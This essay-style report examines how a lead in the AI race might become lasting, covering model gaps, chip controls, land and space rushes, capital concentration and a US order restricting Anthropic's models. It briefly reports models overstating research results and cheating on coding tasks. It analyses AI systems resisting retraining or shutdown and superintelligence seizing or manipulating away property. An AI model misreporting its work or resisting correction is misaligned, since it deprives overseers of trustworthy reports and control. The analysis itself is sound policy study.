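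The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that it works as intended and that nobody loses control of it. Sytsma shows that a lead can still reinforce itself if people remain partly necessary. The assumption about control matters more here because it leaves out the danger that a race might create. The model also leaves out allies and third countries, and it assumes that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. If catching up did get easier, a runaway lead could level off at a very large but finite size. The model compares incomes, so a follower 100 times poorer than the leader could still be richer than it is today.

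### How far behind the followers are

So far, rivals have stayed within months of the leaders. According to the research group Epoch AI, which tracks these gaps, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. By October, they were six to seven months behind at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

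How far China appears to be behind depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% at moving programs from one programming language to another, compared with 44% for DeepSeek's model. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time at a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time. Because the gap varies so much between tests, the performance gap of about 3% reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) can't be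 used to work out how many months China is behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) the day after its release in July. It had beaten the best American models at coding the visible parts of websites. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it was well behind them at hacking. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

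The UK AI Security Institute had already found the gap in hacking ability narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on long tasks. The gap on long tasks may matter more for a lasting lead than scores on short questions, since research consists largely of long tasks. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss any stronger ones that a lab keeps for its own researchers.

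### How followers keep up

Some of the catching up probably comes from distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, though analysts also credit Chinese labs' efficiency. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In The Decoder's view, the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support this accusation. American labs block many answers about hacking, so a rival training on their models' outputs would have fewer such answers to learn from. But the results could also mean that Moonshot put more effort into web design than into hacking.

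Leaders can make distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because American safeguards against copying had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. If that is right, the safeguards have pushed Z.ai towards catching up through more efficient design.

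Labs have trouble keeping what their staff know from competitors. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A researcher who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work, though it's hard to measure how many. Most of these moves are between American labs, so they erode one company's lead over its rivals more than America's lead over other countries.

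### Limits on chips

American controls on chip sales to China have both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to judge them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence for advanced chips even outside China. Those companies could still rent such chips in foreign data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when the data centres supply them with large amounts of computing.

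Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' sources. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the leaders at release, and the leaders keep advancing. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. With a release every year, the lag averages ten months. It would be longer still if having less computing power also made each model weaker.

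Three extra months would be a real setback for China, but they wouldn't by themselves make the American lead grow every year. The lead would keep growing only if American companies turned those months into income and hardware faster than China could build its own chips.

### AI that does AI research

Nearly all the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations involved AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The company also reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

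Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is less encouraging. Its researchers asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't been exposed to. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

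Both findings can be true, because a model can lead many routine projects and write nearly all the code without producing the ideas that matter most. Faster coding also shortens only the part of research spent writing code. If that part used to take 40% of the time and is now ten times as fast, the whole project takes 64% as long as before. Epoch's result is only one test, and labs have released stronger models since.

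Even a large speed-up gives the leader little advantage if its rivals get nearly the same one. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 50% faster, and a follower with a model six months older works 40% faster. The leader then pulls ahead each year by about five weeks of research at the pre-AI pace. The follower could easily make that up by copying. The lead would be self-reinforcing if each new model raised the leader's speed much more than the follower's, or if the leader kept its best models to itself. Anthropic's figures can't settle this because they don't compare its speed-up with its rivals'.

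### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for just over four years, from July 1945, when it tested the first one in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

America used the bomb in war only in August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It then tried to trade its monopoly for international control. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work. America would give up its bombs once inspections were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violators. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

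America's nuclear monopoly didn't give it much control over Soviet behaviour either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, but these weren't equipped to carry nuclear weapons. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade, which the Soviet Union lifted in May 1949.

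One reason was that America had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them kept assembled. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. America was also unwilling to start such a war. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, but Truman never made that threat.

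Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb would work.

In the mid-1950s, America still had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the much smaller Soviet arsenal was enough to make an attack on the Soviet Union very dangerous. This is good evidence that a large military lead can pass without giving its owner lasting control, particularly if the owner is unwilling to use it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a lead in AI might earn income and help to design better AI, while atomic bombs earned no income and couldn't help to design better bombs.

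### Telling a lasting lead from a passing one

The clearest sign of a lasting lead would be rivals taking longer to reach each new level of ability than the last. *How far behind are open models?* uses a method that could reveal this, measuring the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. On one test, the delay between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months. If delays kept growing, for example from 5 months to 6, 8 and 11, that would suggest a lead that reinforces itself, whereas a single jump, as in 5, 5, 8 and 8 months, would suggest a one-time setback such as a new chip rule.

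A record of how long followers took to match the leader leaves out the newest delays, because followers haven't caught up yet. An average of completed delays can therefore make followers look closer than they are. Measuring the lead in months can also hide a growing gap when progress speeds up. If the leader starts improving twice as fast, a follower that stays six months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

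The measurements up to October 2026 don't show delays lengthening steadily. The limits on copying and chips may lengthen them in 2027, but that alone would be weak evidence about AI research. A better test is whether American labs with plenty of chips also fall further behind the leader with each new generation of models, since export rules couldn't explain that.

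## Races for resources that nobody owns yet

Even a short lead in AI could have permanent effects if the leader used it to take things that rivals couldn't take back. Most valuable things on Earth already have owners, but the high seas, the Moon, the asteroids and nearly all of the Sun's energy don't. Under a rule of first possession, these would go to whoever took them first, which gives people a reason to arrive too soon.

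### Occupying a plot too early

Suppose farming a certain plot would lose 10 a year until the end of year 10, while the nearest town is still small, and earn 20 a year after that. A secure owner leaves the plot empty for those ten years. At 20% interest, the later income is worth 100 at the end of year 10, so the empty plot is worth about 16 today.

If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, claimants will come earlier and earlier, like the inventors in Barzel's model, until the early losses, with interest, use up the whole gain. If $L$ is the yearly loss, $G$ the later yearly gain and $i$ the interest rate, the first settler arrives $T$ years early, where

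$$(1+i)^T = 1 + \frac{G}{L}$$

The right-hand side is 3, and $1.2^6$ is about 2.99. The settler therefore arrives at the end of year 4, farms at a loss for six years and ends up no better off than without the plot.

At 10% interest, $T$ is about 11.5 years, so someone would occupy the plot today. Ten years of losses would then total 159, and the later income would be worth 200. Rivals would compete for the difference of 41 in other ways, such as hiring guards.

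In the models in Lueck's *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995), claimants waste less of the prize when one has much lower costs than the others. Suppose one farmer would lose only 4 a year on the plot. That farmer needs to arrive just before the others would, at the end of year 4, and loses about 40 to gain 100. A country with far better AI than anyone else might be in this position in space. It would waste less of the prize than equal rivals would and keep the rest.

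Lueck also distinguishes between owning a whole stock and owning only what one takes from it. People race to claim land because whoever claims a plot owns all its future harvests, while fishing crews take too many fish because they own only what they catch. Companies that drill into the same oil field also extract it badly. Haddock describes how they put their wells too close together and pump too fast, which reduces the total they recover.

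### The American land rushes

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, an American settler could get up to 160 acres of federal land free by living on it and farming it for five years. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) argues that the offer drew people west too early and wasted much of the land's value.

At noon on 22 April 1889, settlers on horses and in wagons raced from a starting line to claim surveyed lots in Oklahoma, although some, known as Sooners, had already sneaked in. The government later gave away other Oklahoma land by lottery. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compared the two methods and found that competition used up "some, if not all" of participants' gains from the free land, though the costs differed between the methods. Land records suggest that eyewitnesses greatly exaggerated the size of the crowds, so the rushes may have wasted less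 than people once thought.

Some of the damage from free land may have lasted. Allen and Leonard (2021) compared homesteads with land the government had sold for cash, and found that homesteading has a negative effect on land use today. They suggest that the early settlers hindered later development. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds lower incomes and property values today in areas with more homesteading.

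A government might still want a rush. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, argued that settlers helped the United States hold land that others also claimed, at less cost than policing it with soldiers. Allen later extended the argument to land grants for railways, which also brought people west quickly and let the government sell other land afterwards. The argument explains the early homesteads better than the late ones. About 69% of the homesteads from 1862 to 1960 were issued between 1895 and 1930, when no foreign power threatened America's hold on the West.

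Even where Allen is right, someone else lost much of what the United States gained. Haddock points out that the land was legally unowned only because the American government didn't recognise the American Indians already living there as owners.

### Who can own part of the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space freely, but Article II forbids "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". The treaty created no court or police force to enforce this ban, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes.

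The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly say who owns ice once someone has mined it. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues that Article II doesn't necessarily prevent mining, as long as the miner claims no territory. The United States took this view in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles for space exploration with 70 signatories, also allow mining, but they aren't binding. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

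In Lueck's terms, these national laws treat lunar ice like fish. Two companies in the same crater would each own only what they dug up, so each would have reason to dig fast. There would also be a race for the best sites, because a working base keeps others away even if its owner has no title to the ground. The United States and China both want bases near the lunar south pole, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* (2026). Allen's argument about settlers also applies, since a government that can't legally claim a site could still benefit from getting its companies there first.

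Orbits around Earth already have both problems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates satellites' radio frequencies and generally gives priority to whoever files first. Filing is cheap, and in 2021 Rwanda filed plans for more than 300,000 satellites. Operators of large constellations must now launch their satellites in stages or lose part of their claim. This rule discourages empty claims but, like the Homestead Act's requirement to farm for five years, it rewards people for arriving before they are needed. Each new satellite also adds a risk of collisions that falls mostly on other operators.

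### From a lead in AI to a lead in resources

Advanced AI could make these races much more valuable to win by designing and running robots that build more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that people now use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans would provide a hundred times current energy use, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that. They worry that the first country or company able to do this would build on the high seas or in space, where others would struggle to dislodge it even if its legal claim was weak.

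Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose better AI raises one country's share of world output to 90%. Eventually its technology stops improving, other countries copy it, and its share of output falls. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it keeps that share of the energy even after everyone has the same technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the energy, or only about 60%.

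That depends partly on how quickly the machines multiply. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of self-copying solar collectors and keep building until no sunlight is left to claim. If the collectors double every $D$ months and the first country starts $H$ months earlier, it has $2^{H/D}$ times as many as the second once both are building.

| Collectors double every | First country's share, 3-month lead | First country's share, 12-month lead |
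|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54% | 67% |
| 3 months | 67% | 94% |
| 1 month | 89% | over 99.9% |

Forethought estimated that factories and robots would double about once a year soon after AGI, though according to a later note they might double faster. At one doubling a year, a lead of a few months, like the one American labs seem to have now, would win little more than half of the unclaimed resources. Such a lead would be decisive only if factories and robots doubled about once a month.

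*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that moving first brings a larger advantage. On its assumptions, a rival who starts four years late has to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. The first country might gain time by disguising its solar collectors as part of an asteroid mine, though the essay gives only a 20% chance that anyone could do this, and even then only briefly. Countries could also put collectors closer to the Sun to shade their rivals' collectors. That would start another race, towards orbits where the collectors overheat, and countries would put most of their effort into taking sunlight from each other.

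One reader commented that a country able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth. The reader argued that everyone with the technology would start at once, so nobody would get a head start of several years. Another pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that a programme big enough to create it would be hard to hide. Both objections are good reasons to doubt a secret grab, but they don't rule out an open one by a country far ahead in AI.

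A different objection, from Forethought, is that American AI companies would earn a lot by helping foreign manufacturers build robots, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The robots would then be spread around the world from the start, unless the American government blocked the sales. Rivals might also use force to stop a country from taking most of the solar system, a possibility that Forethought deliberately sets aside.

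A leader might try to stop others from following. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* examines whether a country could leave Earth and then fill the orbits behind it with sand or ball bearings. It concludes that this could ruin the most useful satellite orbits, but that rockets could probably still pass through, especially with better shielding.

Beyond the solar system, an early start might matter even more. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) argues that sending one self-copying probe would take few resources, and that whoever chose to expand as fast as possible would control nearly all the universe's resources.

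Society as a whole has hardly any reason to hurry. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that such resources would last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them. If a country claimed them a year sooner, almost all of its gain would come from whoever would otherwise have had them.

Distant resources may also have little effect on how fast companies move today. At 10% interest, an asteroid mine that will be worth 1,000 in 40 years is worth about 22 now. A government that thinks in centuries, or a founder who wants to shape the far future, may care much more about such resources than an ordinary shareholder does.

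### Making it pointless to rush

A government that owned the plot could auction it today. Bidders would offer up to 16, and the buyer would leave the plot empty until year 10, so the plot's value would go to the public instead of being wasted. The buyer must be free to wait, because a rule requiring the owner to farm the land would bring back the early losses. Haddock notes that the United States sells mineral rights on its continental shelf roughly this way. He also considers a tax that rises with the value of the land, but officials would need a lot of information to set it correctly.

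No government owns the Moon, so none can auction it. Haddock warned that if countries could gain by claiming such places, they would race to make claims instead. An auction in space would therefore need a seller that the main powers accept. A UN committee is discussing rules for space resources and planned to hold the first of six extra meetings on 24 September 2026, according to Ünüvar (2026) in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*.

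The deep seabed shows what shared ownership might look like. Under the UN's law of the sea, the seabed beyond national limits belongs to all humanity, and an international authority issues licences to mine it. A company may have to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the authority reserves one for itself or for developing countries. Since the company doesn't know which site it will get, it has no reason to offer a bad one. But the United States never joined the agreement, and in 2025 it moved to license seabed mining under its own law.

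Dividing resources in advance would also change the incentives in the AI race. Suppose the winner, lab A or lab B, also got first pick of unowned resources worth 1,000. The prize would rise from 400 to 1,400. A would then pay up to 700 to turn its even chance into a certainty, instead of 200, and if hurrying still cost 50, it would accept up to a 46% added chance of catastrophe, instead of 37.5%. If A and B each owned half of the resources whoever won, the prize would fall back to 400. Each would also have another 500 to lose in a catastrophe, so A would accept at most about a 17% added chance of one.

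Several proposals aim to settle the rules before anyone arrives. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* calls for agreement before anyone draws the first perimeter there. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary bans on taking resources beyond Earth, a requirement for UN approval, or agreements that take effect only once the technology exists. Some scientists want a moratorium on lunar industry to protect the Moon's environment, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*. A moratorium would delay the waste, but unless it also set out who would own what afterwards, countries would still have reason to prepare for its end.

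Countries will probably find it easier to agree on shares while each could still lose the race. Once one country is clearly ahead, it gives up more by sharing, and its rivals have less to offer in return. Even an early agreement would need a way to hold the eventual leader to it.

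## Whose property rights would hold, and who would gain from speed

In the example of labs A and B, the winner could collect 20 a year for 20 years only because courts enforced its contracts and the government let it keep the money. AI powerful enough to transform the economy might also change who can enforce a claim, and that would change who gains from getting the AI sooner.

### If today's owners keep what they own

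In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel assume that property rights hold and that machines can eventually do all the work people do. They conclude that whoever was richest when that happened, or their heirs, would end up with nearly everything, especially those who saved the most.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because machines and workers have been complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and each worker earned more.

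Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Below 1, machines and workers are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which a third goes to the owners of capital. If the number of machines then grows to $k$ times today's while the number of workers stays the same, a standard production formula gives

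$$\frac{\text{income from capital}}{\text{wages}} = \frac{1}{2}\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 for complements and 2 for substitutes.

| | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| 4 times the machines, complements | 133 | 119 | 15 | 11% |
| 4 times the machines, substitutes | 178 | 89 | 89 | 50% |
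| 100 times the machines, complements | 149 | 149 | under 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 times the machines, substitutes | 1,600 | 267 | 1,333 | 83% |

If machines complement workers, people who accumulate machines eventually earn almost nothing from them, so this kind of inequality corrects itself. If machines substitute for workers, wages quadruple but income from capital rises 40-fold. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that machines have not been good substitutes for American workers. They expect AI and robots to change that, and capital's share of income to rise towards 100%.

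How much people save would then matter far more than how hard they work. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and capital earns 20% a year. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests half, the first will be about 33 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Rich families also tend to earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large investors.

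Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. Many people's main asset is a house, which would do little to help them in an automated economy. For the price of the median American house, someone could buy 400 acres of Montana pasture, which would be more useful because it could hold solar panels.

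Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up. They have grown by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive, but this wouldn't help much if labour had little value. Natural resources would be a weak substitute, since they account for only about 5% of the world's income.

On these assumptions, people who have jobs but no savings would be worse off if transformative AI arrived earlier. Someone who expects to work for another 20 years and saves $10,000 a year would end up with $200,000 before interest. If machines replaced them after five years, they would have $50,000 and no wages from which to save more.

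### Two economic objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. Unless labour becomes completely worthless, a 100% share would require people to keep adding machines forever. They will do that only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress raises the amount a machine must earn because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn at least 33% of its price a year.

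In the substitutes case above, the return on a new machine falls as machines multiply, but never below a third of its starting level. If it started at 60% a year, it would drop to 33% once there were about nine times as many machines as today. Investment would then only replace old machines, and capital's share would settle at about 61%. If the return started above 99%, it would never drop to 33%, and capital's share would keep rising towards 100%. Forethought estimates that factories and robots might double about once a year, which implies a return high enough to keep capital's share rising, at least until land, energy or materials ran short.

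Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global tax on capital that takes proportionally more from the rich. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If a tax takes half of what capital earns, investments have to earn 8% before tax, and people stop building machines that earn less. Workers who still use machines then have fewer of them, so their wages fall. A global tax stops owners from moving their capital abroad, but they can still spend their money instead of investing it.

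This is a strong objection while most people still live on wages. It matters less once machines have replaced workers, because there are hardly any wages left to lower, though the tax would still slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth. In a later addition, they note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid the slowdown but would not stop ownership from concentrating.

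The technology analyst Ben Thompson is less worried about inequality. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything they need, whether or not they own robots. He also expects new jobs to appear, as they did when the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later. He thinks people will keep paying for things because another person made them.

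Cheap goods don't help someone with no income, so the first argument depends on some redistribution. It could be small, because if output per person were 100 times today's, a 1% tax on that output would give everyone today's average income. Whether anyone would collect and share out that tax is a political question.

### If power decides who owns what

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys people and the property laws of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they leave the most doubtful ones unstated. These are that people survive, own most of the capital and invest it sensibly in a world of much better minds, and that everyone respects property claims of any size. Mowshowitz worries that great wealth turns into power, but extreme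 inequality alone doesn't trouble him. He would happily live a very long life with a thousand times his present wealth while someone else owned galaxies.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power even if the economy no longer needed them. A group can have influence because others need its work or because it can do great damage, and technology may give many people the ability to do such damage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If people could still do great damage, a government would see a large population as a danger and have a reason to shrink it. He seems right that the ability to cause destruction is a poor foundation for democracy.

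Some writers on AI safety expect even the winning lab's shares to become worthless. They are responding to half-serious speculation that AI shares will one day buy galaxies. They argue that property has always depended on someone with the power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. A chief executive with a loyal superintelligence would be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to demand it. A superintelligence that nominally respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. And one that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

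Scott Alexander has defended the opposite possibility, that money and shares could keep their value, as one scenario among several. He agrees that nobody will get anything if AI pursues its own goals. But AI might instead follow the published instructions its company trains it on, which tell it to serve users and obey the law. Anyone who wanted to change those instructions to seize power would need cooperation or silence from safety researchers, other staff, shareholders and the government. Alexander noted that researchers unhappy with OpenAI's leadership have tended to quit and found competitors, which makes a secret plot look hard. A quick transition may also leave no time to replace the existing order.

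Others in the discussion pointed out that current models don't reliably follow instructions, since they sometimes cheat on programming tasks. They also thought a whole company might turn AI against outsiders more easily than one executive could turn it against the company. Alexander's scenario seems possible, but shareholders need the AI to follow its instructions and the people giving those instructions to keep honouring the shares.

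Doubt that property rights would hold should make ordinary shareholders less keen to race. For lab A, turning an even chance of winning into a certainty was worth 200. If A thought it had only a one-in-four chance of keeping the prize, the same change would be worth 50, equal to the cost of hurrying. But weak property rights could make the prize larger for someone who expects to control the AI personally, because the winner might also be able to take what others own.

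### What the US government did to one lab

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

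An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

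Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order was the first time the department had treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. On 26 June it allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. By then, one of Anthropic's customers had sued to overturn the order. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks after the order, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

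The administration has since written a framework for testing models before release. It calls the framework voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only".

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California blocked one of these designations as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

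An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the label, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

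These disputes show that the US government can within hours stop a lab from selling its best models, and that courts take months to decide whether the government may restrict the lab's business. They aren't examples of expropriation, because Anthropic's investors kept their shares and the company kept its models and profits. American law generally requires the government to pay for property it takes, but rarely for rules that only make property less valuable. Regulating a lab is therefore a cheaper way for the government to gain control over AI than seizing the lab.

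Investors don't seem to have expected the government to seize Anthropic, since in November they paid a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic had close rivals, and the government could buy similar models from them. If one lab had AI that could overpower every army, a government would gain far more by taking over the lab and would have more reason to fear leaving it independent.

### Selling shares to the world

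Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes making seizure less likely by giving more people a stake. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to investors everywhere, including rival governments. A single country might be able to own up to 20%. In return, the host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks that existing company law is more reliable than a new international body, and that powerful people would defend a company they partly owned.

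Bostrom compares this with an American project owned equally by all US citizens. They make up 4.2% of the world's population, so the Gini coefficient for worldwide ownership would be about 0.96. Share ownership around the world is slightly less concentrated, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This is a fair point against nationalising for the sake of equality, but most people would own almost nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence. They would depend mainly on taxes, charities, and funds that bought shares on their behalf.

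If AI made its owners extremely rich, charity might be enough to provide for everyone else. Bostrom calculates that an owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away one of them could provide everyone alive with ten solar systems. He doesn't want to rely on charity, partly because nobody knows how generous people would be after such a change.

He also hopes that shared ownership would make rivals less desperate to win. In the example of labs A and B, if each lab's owners held 20% of the other lab, A's owners would gain 80 by hurrying instead of 150, so they would still hurry. Hurrying would stop being profitable only once each group owned about 43% of the other lab, more than twice the limit Bostrom suggests for one country. This calculation includes only money, and governments that race for security would need even stronger reasons to hold back.

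The plan's weakest point is the promise not to interfere. Bostrom suggests backing it with treaties, data centres spread over several countries, and digital keys that would let a group of foreign governments shut down the American data centres if the United States broke its word. But keeping data centres and models abroad would make it harder for the American government to stop a dangerous system. Critics doubt that any government would keep such a promise when the stakes were high enough. Bostrom replied that this affects the plan's chances more than its merits, and that foreign demand for American bonds shows continuing trust in the country's financial promises. The June order supports the critics, because it cut off foreign customers and staff without warning.

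The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that secure shares would reward lab leaders and early investors for putting everyone in danger. Bostrom answered that society doesn't currently tax people for adding to such risks and that punishing them afterwards may be unwise. He would allow higher taxes, though not close to 100%. Dai's objection matters more for a race than Bostrom's answer suggests, because promising winners that they can keep nearly everything also raises the reward for future haste, however society treats past risk-taking.

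### Letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems as capable as people own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. They want to prevent a war between people and AI, and their proposal doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to its maker, which has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. The system would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to disable it before it could. Suppose each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from a fight, while a side that attacks first gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two countries when the danger is low, so both sides attack.

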